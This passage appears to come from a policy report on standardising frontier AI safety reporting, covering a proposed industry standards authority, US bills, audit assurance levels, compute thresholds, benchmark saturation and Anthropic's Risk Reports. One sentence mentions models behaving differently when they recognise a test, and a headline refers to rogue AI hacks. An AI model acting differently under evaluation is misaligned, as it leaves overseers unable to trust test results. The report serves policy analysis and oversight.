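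OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, which are also members of the Forum (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set rules for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

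The companies modeled the new authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. FINRA is also an industry body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, whereas the new authority would have no government supervisor. The companies had wanted a government supervisor, but the White House could not agree on an executive order to create one.

Membership is also in doubt. Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of reporting by The Information, says the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to competitors. Its choice of staff could win over some critics, since Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is among those being discussed for scientific adviser, but the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

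Existing government bodies could do this work. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the UK AI Security Institute published technical guidance in October on gaps in testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, though Li reports that some people planning the new authority doubt CAISI has enough resources. Both agencies have expertise and no product to sell, but they can't speak for other governments, and a company may worry about showing its failures to an agency that could later help regulate it.

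International standards bodies are further from setting a standard for safety reports. OpenAI says its legal framework draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Such a standard mostly sets out the procedures a company should have, much as Responsible Care's codes did, and leaves the company to decide which test results to publish. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes work by the Appia Foundation to make companies' practices compatible across organisations and countries.

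An outside body can bring the companies together. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI accepted ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, after about two months of talks. But broad principles are much easier to sign than definitions, and the Protocol's drafters needed three years rather than two months.

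### The next law

Developers expect more legislation. In September OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

Three bills in Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would set government safety standards and put government evaluators inside the companies.
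- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check models, as MONITOR also would.

None of the three would override stricter state laws, so a developer that helped write a federal format might still have to comply with several states' laws.

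The first American AI laws let each company keep its own format, so they put less pressure on companies to agree than the Protocol's drafters had felt. A federal law with government standards would put more pressure on them, and a developer whose reports already resembled those standards would have less to change. According to Li, the White House told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it went further. That gives them a reason to converge, but it also lets them delay a law by failing to agree.

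### Who asks for the reports and who can act on them

Frontier AI only partly meets the condition that an intermediary demands reports. METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute compare what developers publish, and the Institute also surveys them. A developer that ignores these groups loses some reputation but probably few customers. Companies had more reason to answer CDP's questionnaires because CDP sent them on behalf of large investors.

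Safety institutes see more than the public does. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with them. If an institute required every developer to submit the same details before it tested a model, a common reporting format could spread quickly. To enforce this, the institute would need either the legal power to test models or developers that wanted its approval enough to comply.

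Government buyers and insurers may have more influence than campaign groups, because they can withhold money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls on governments to require safety audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. A developer that ignores a campaign group's survey might answer the same questions to win a defence contract.

Investors do not yet seem to be pressing companies in general to discuss AI's dangers. In October 2026 Saeri and colleagues at MIT published a study of 200 large listed companies, made up of the world's 100 largest and a random 100 of the next 900. Most of them use AI rather than develop the most advanced models. The researchers used a language model and human reviewers to check 539 public documents for any recognition of 24 AI risks.

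Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or companies racing each other at the expense of safety, although experts in an earlier survey had rated both among the most severe risks.

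Saeri and colleagues also found that, among listed companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Companies may talk more about discrimination because customers already complain about it and anti-discrimination law is familiar. Companies that the experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

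These figures cover only public statements, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, which at the time included Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks discuss dangerous capabilities at length. The study is therefore better evidence about the wider market than about frontier developers. It suggests that a large company can say nothing about AI risk without investors assuming the worst, contrary to what unravelling predicts.

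Saeri and colleagues recommend that every company report on a core set of risks, plus others specific to its industry and its role in AI. This would resemble SASB's industry lists, though someone would still have to send companies the questions.

### A dozen companies with a lot to lose

Frontier AI partly meets the condition that joining should place little burden on a firm. Writing the report is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences would be enough to answer many of STREAM's items. Disclosing the information is the larger burden, because competitors may benefit from it, lawyers may use it as evidence, and attackers may learn from it how to make something dangerous.

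Because there are few frontier AI developers, they can agree on a standard more easily, but they also have less reason to. Thousands of companies disclose through CDP, and nobody could compare their emissions if each used its own method. By contrast, a specialist can read all twelve published AI safety frameworks, and SaferAI has shown that a small team can compare them.

A single refusal also does more damage to a standard in a small industry. Readers can still compare forty-nine cement companies if a fiftieth stays out. But if one of the three leading AI developers refuses, readers may know nothing about the most capable model, and the other two developers may wonder why they are disclosing their own failures.

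### Secrecy and what silence means

When a developer publishes nothing about a danger, outsiders cannot tell whether it never tested the model, tested it badly or found something alarming. As in Dye's model, this uncertainty protects companies with bad results. The need to keep weapons-related information secret also gives companies a respectable reason not to publish.

Suppose ten developers say nothing about their models' biological abilities. Four never ran a proper test, three found a serious danger, and three found little danger but withheld the details for security reasons. A reader who knows these numbers gives each silent developer a 30% chance of hiding a serious danger. If a trusted institute then vouches for the models of the three developers that found little danger, seven developers remain silent and the chance rises to 43%. If the four that never ran a proper test must also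 say so, only the three that found a serious danger remain silent.

Blank fields create the same problem. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a one-page summary of a model's tests that covers the languages and abilities tested, safety results and outside risk assessments. It is separate from Reuel and colleagues' cards, despite the similar name. When they filled one in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, every safety field read "N.A." Readers learn from this that Dhar and colleagues found no evidence, but not whether any exists. A better form would make the developer choose between "not tested", "tested but withheld" and a result.

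STREAM lets a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a safety institute, which then provides a statement for the public report. The developer still gets credit for the item. This keeps instructions for making a pathogen out of the report without letting the developer use security as an excuse to omit everything else.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) goes further by proposing to standardise who receives which information. Under this *differential disclosure*, governments would get all of it, including how a company trains its models and what it plans to train next. Other developers and selected independent experts would learn about test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards, but not commercial secrets. For example, an incident report sent to a competitor would describe how someone misused the model,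 but not the data behind it.

A developer would receive other developers' information only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to join despite the drawbacks, because a company that stays out misses warnings about attacks that may soon affect its own models. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually while they report in good faith.

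The main drawback is that the public would receive little of this information. A company could be open with its government and competitors but publish a vague system card, and critics without access would have to trust experts who may not be free to explain their conclusions. People who worked at Google DeepMind helped write the paper, and the plan does suit developers well. The plan is still the more realistic option for information that would help an attacker.

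Kolt and colleagues also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage thorough testing. In the example of ten silent developers, such a duty might have led one of the three that found a danger not to test for it, like the four that never did. A rule would therefore have to require testing as well as disclosure.

### Checks and assurance levels

Checks are partly in place, but the state laws' fines and the coming Illinois audits mostly concern whether a company followed its own framework. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The usefulness of these audits will depend on what the auditors can see.

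Brundage and colleagues would standardise this with four AI Assurance Levels, indicating how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2 the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. At level 3 the auditor would take still less on trust, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

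They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The levels resemble the choice between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance for emissions reports, and have the same weakness, since a company may buy the cheapest level and advertise that it passed an audit. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain work from the plan.

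Even level 1 would need rules on independence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want a separate body to inspect the auditors, as already happens with auditors of American public companies. The planned industry authority would also certify auditors, but the companies being audited would run the body that decides who may audit them.

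### A subject that outruns the standard

Frontier AI most clearly fails the last condition, because a benchmark can stop being informative before a committee agrees on how to report it.

Timing reports to model releases is already out of date in one respect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that system cards published this way may omit what a company does with models internally, such as using them for AI research. It proposes either a separate public report or a fuller private one to a regulator or trusted evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, which would at least stop companies from relying on an old result.

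Developers could agree to report the model version, the number of test runs, the safeguards in force and who checked the result, even while they continue to change the tests. This information should be useful whatever the test is.

### Whether to fix a format now

The argument for choosing a format now is that companies are already building systems around their own. Each new law adds a document for them to maintain, which makes them less willing to change formats. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the norms forming now will be hard to revise if a major incident forces governments to act in a hurry. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that requirements for reporting on models should probably be quite specific. When formats compete, a reluctant company can also choose the one that makes it look best.

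The argument for waiting is that nobody knows which measures predict harm. Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they act too late. They see California's law as a way to gather evidence first. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM a first version and expect some of it to be wrong. Using several formats side by side might show which questions produce useful answers, but only if someone compares the results.

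Reuel and colleagues argue that one more standard will not solve a coordination problem, and that developers can avoid the choice if a shared system translates their existing formats into a common record. This is practical with so few frontier developers, and it lets each keep changing its own card. But the common record would still lack any setting that a developer never published.

Facts about whether and how a developer ran a test are the best candidates for a fixed format. Fixing these soon carries little risk, because if a field proves useless, a company has only written one unnecessary sentence. A common threshold for danger is a much bigger commitment, because companies would design their safeguards around it and regulators might write it into law. The evidence for choosing one is still poor.

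## Which weak measures frontier safety reports could fix in place

Legislators have already chosen a common threshold that measures the computing power used to train a model rather than the model's danger. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and similar laws in New York and Illinois use the same figure. Companies and their assessors also rely on four other weak measures: test scores, statements that a model has not crossed a threshold, comparisons with rivals' models, and scorecards that mostly check which topics a document covers.

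### The 10²⁶ line

A computing threshold lets a company and its regulator identify the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone has tested them. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model even though neither stage alone would have exceeded the threshold.

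The definition does not mention the computing that a company spends on experiments to find better training methods, which can improve a model without adding to its count. More training does not guarantee a better model either. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model of its time, but assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

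In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's remarks in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figures include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to have counted operations much as SB 53 does. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

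Training one model above SB 53's compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the company must publish transparency reports and report incidents only for models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so readers have probably lost little information so far. They would lose more if a company had a capable model below the threshold and bad results it preferred not to publish.

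The line can quickly lose its meaning. Suppose that in January 2026, training a model with a certain set of abilities takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that better methods divide that number by six each year.

| January | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The training compute needed for the same abilities falls below the 10²⁶ threshold after about seven months and below a 10²⁵ threshold after about 23. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore keeps those abilities covered for only about 15 more months. The threshold works better if its purpose is just to identify the companies with the largest models, since those models may keep growing.

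Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk, and regulators can designate other models on different grounds.

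The investor David Sacks objects that a 10²⁵ training-compute threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His objection is reasonable because the methods that let Anthropic train a strong model with less computing will also reach start-ups. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 could exempt them from the heaviest duties.

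It is less clear whether a serious incident has already escaped regulation because of the line. McCandlish blames reliance on it for leaving the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said only that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That statement could equally refer to the law's narrow definition of an incident.

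The number is hard to change, partly because three legislatures would have to act. Singer and colleagues also expect California's early choices, including which companies to cover, to shape its approach for years. SB 53 directs the officials who recommend new definitions to consider whether a company could apply them before training a model and whether outsiders could verify the result. Computing does well on the first criterion, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because companies usually keep their figures secret. Outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's figures until it published them.

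A possible successor appeared in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's *pretraining loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki proposed that each company commit not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Within about a month, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with the equivalent curve for Anthropic, a rival company.

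Kaplan also warned that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A company could make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss. Loss does reflect better pretraining methods, which a count of operations does not.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test of dangerous abilities gets closer to what readers want to know, but only while it is hard enough. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the test is *saturated* and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. For the general-knowledge test MMLU, for example, Understanding AI gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

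Tests of more advanced work have saturated faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce research results. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

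Saturation is a particular problem for safety frameworks, because an easy test can rule out an ability better than it can show that a model has it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards because its tests could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though they had not established that it did. Anthropic's best task-based tests of a model's ability to automate AI research had also saturated by August 2026, according to a commentary on its second Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

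A score also depends on how hard the tester tried to draw out the ability, a process researchers call *elicitation*. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt, it will usually fail when the tester allows only one, but has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Giving the model better tools or removing its safeguards can also change the result. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR has raised the concern that this weakens assessments of their alignment, according to PulseAugur.

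Trials with people are less prone to saturation. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps. Such trials are slow, though. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, concluded in a call for proposals that capability tests were not on track to play the role companies and governments expected.

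Companies can easily stop reporting any particular benchmark. They stopped reporting MMLU scores once the scores stopped improving, and didn't need a convenor to agree. Safety tests may be slightly harder to drop if a company has named them in its framework, because SB 53 requires it to publish a justification for any material change to the framework. But a company can also drop a test because a new model did alarmingly well on it, and readers can then no longer follow the trend.

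### Statements that a model stayed below a threshold

Many system cards reduce a long list of tests to one conclusion, that the model did not cross a capability threshold. Readers can take this to mean that the model is safe enough to release with its current safeguards. But the developer usually set the threshold, chose the tests and judged the results.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows what such a conclusion can leave out, because METR could compare the public version with a private one. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated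 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If an estimate of 1.97 were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the true figure exceeded the threshold of 2 would be a little under half.

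METR itself estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR team agreed, but 1.3 or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. A yes-or-no answer leaves out that range. Readers also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

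This evidence exists only because Anthropic allowed a review by an outside organisation. A rival that published the same sentence without one would have drawn less criticism.

SB 53 does little to discourage bare statements, since a short summary carries less legal risk for a developer than an estimate and a range. Commitments to honour a threshold may also be weak. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously risky model even if it technically stays below the threshold. If he is right, stated thresholds would have little influence on what companies do.

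### Danger compared with rivals' models

Some companies assess how much danger a model adds to what is already available. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

Suppose every company follows a rule that a new model may add no more than 10% to the risk from existing models. Eight releases that each add the full 10% would all comply with the rule, but together they would raise the risk to about 2.1 times its original level.

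Comparing a model with those already available is still useful for deciding whether to release it. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding another one protects few people. But the comparison measures the effect of one company's decision, not how dangerous its model is. The market-based figure for electricity emissions causes similar confusion.

A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, prevents this drift, but it becomes harder to apply each year because testers have to recreate what people could do with tools that have since changed. Competition also favours the relative measure. A company that published only the total risk from its model would look worse than a rival that published only the increase, even if the two models were identical.

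### Scorecards that reward coverage

Outside scorecards help readers compare long documents, but most scorecards depend on what a company has written. In SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks, for example, a company gets credit for describing a process even if the process is poor.

On SaferAI's scale, a company gets 10% for merely acknowledging a topic and 25% for covering it partially with limited information. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, going from 0% to 25% on twenty of them would add nearly eight points. That would lift a company from the median of 18% to just above the third-best score, G42's 24%, even if it changed nothing about how it trained or tested its models. The real weights differ, so the gain could be larger or smaller.

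SaferAI also publishes suggestions for improving every score. A company could use them to improve its risk management or just to write a document that scores higher, and SaferAI would have trouble telling which it had done.

SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed so that readers can track progress, and the Future of Life Institute has already reused its indicators. But SaferAI's measure is probably the easiest of the five to change. The first edition, in 2024, assessed all of a company's public documents, while the later one covered only frameworks. Changing the method would become much harder if insurers or government buyers wrote a minimum score into their contracts.

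### Why publish weak measures at all

A company that waited for a good measure of danger might publish nothing for years. Even a poor measure gives readers something to compare and critics something definite to criticize. Stelling and colleagues add that one company's specific commitment makes it harder for rivals to claim that such a commitment is impractical.

Anthropic's first two Risk Reports give this argument some support. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The commentary on the August report describes the rating as staying at "low", so Anthropic had apparently already raised it from "very low", and METR's criticism is a likely reason.

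The August report rated two other dangers as more severe than before. One was help with known chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic reassessed after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. Readers could see the change because the company had used the same labels both times.

Critics of the electricity rule and of the CVSS severity score also published good evidence, but both measures stayed in use. Anthropic, however, could change its rating alone, and no target or contract depended on the words "very low". Weak measures are therefore easier to correct before other companies, targets or contracts depend on them.

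### Ways to keep a format open

#### Review dates

A review date puts a measure on the agenda but does not make anyone change it. Project Zero planned to shorten its deadline in 2022 but left it unchanged until AI sped up the search for flaws. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's staff began revising the electricity rule in 2022 and will need until 2028 to finish. SB 53's yearly review may also leave its definitions unchanged, since the Legislature can ignore the recommendations.

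If the number changed automatically, the burden would fall on whoever wanted to keep the old one. Project Zero's new schedule of cuts works this way, though the first cut has not happened yet. Legislators could also lower the computing threshold on a schedule. At the sixfold rate in the earlier example, it would have to fall tenfold about every 15 months to keep covering the same abilities, and it would soon reach the small companies Sacks worries about.

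#### Two measures together

Companies that reported two figures for electricity emissions still preferred the lower one, because they could choose which to use for their targets. But reporting both meant that many already knew how to calculate the location-based figure, so the ISSB could require it in its climate standard. Reporting two measures seems to help most when a rule also specifies which one to use for which purpose.

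Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. Readers could easily mistake the amount of research done by AI for a measure of how fast models are improving. In informal polls that METR saw, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Publishing either number alone would mislead readers.

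#### Raw results

Of these safeguards, publishing raw data has the best record, because outsiders can apply a better measure to the data later. Researchers used the EU's register of emissions from individual plants to test a British reporting law that the register's designers had not had in mind. King and Lenox used data from the Toxics Release Inventory to weight chemicals by toxicity instead of adding up pounds. Neither study required the companies to agree to a new format.

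AI companies can't publish everything, since the answers to a biological weapons test could help an attacker. SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the redacted information for five years. The retention rule covers only what a company removes from a published document, not the full test records an auditor would need to rescore an old model with a new method. Requiring companies to keep more records for longer would cost little compared with training the model.

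#### Change logs

A log of policy changes helps readers notice when a company weakens a promise. Project Zero publicly explained each new version of its policy, so outsiders can tell which planned cuts it never made. Anthropic was similarly open when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it did not restore the pledge after being criticized. A log is much better than changing a policy silently, but it only helps if a reader can act on it.

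#### An independent revision body

Companies that report under a standard have an interest in how it changes. On the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's board, the members from business and finance have enough votes to block a revision, as do the researchers. Project Zero had the advantage of being independent of the vendors it pressured, so it could change its deadline without their consent. But users had no vote either, so the process was still not representative.

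Controlling a standard's text may not be enough to fix a weak measure. FIRST could relabel its CVSS scores, but it could not rewrite the payment-card rules and government directives that relied on them. A body that revised AI safety reports would face the same problem if state laws copied its thresholds as fixed numbers. Laws could instead refer to the current edition of a standard, although legislators may not want to give an outside body that much power.
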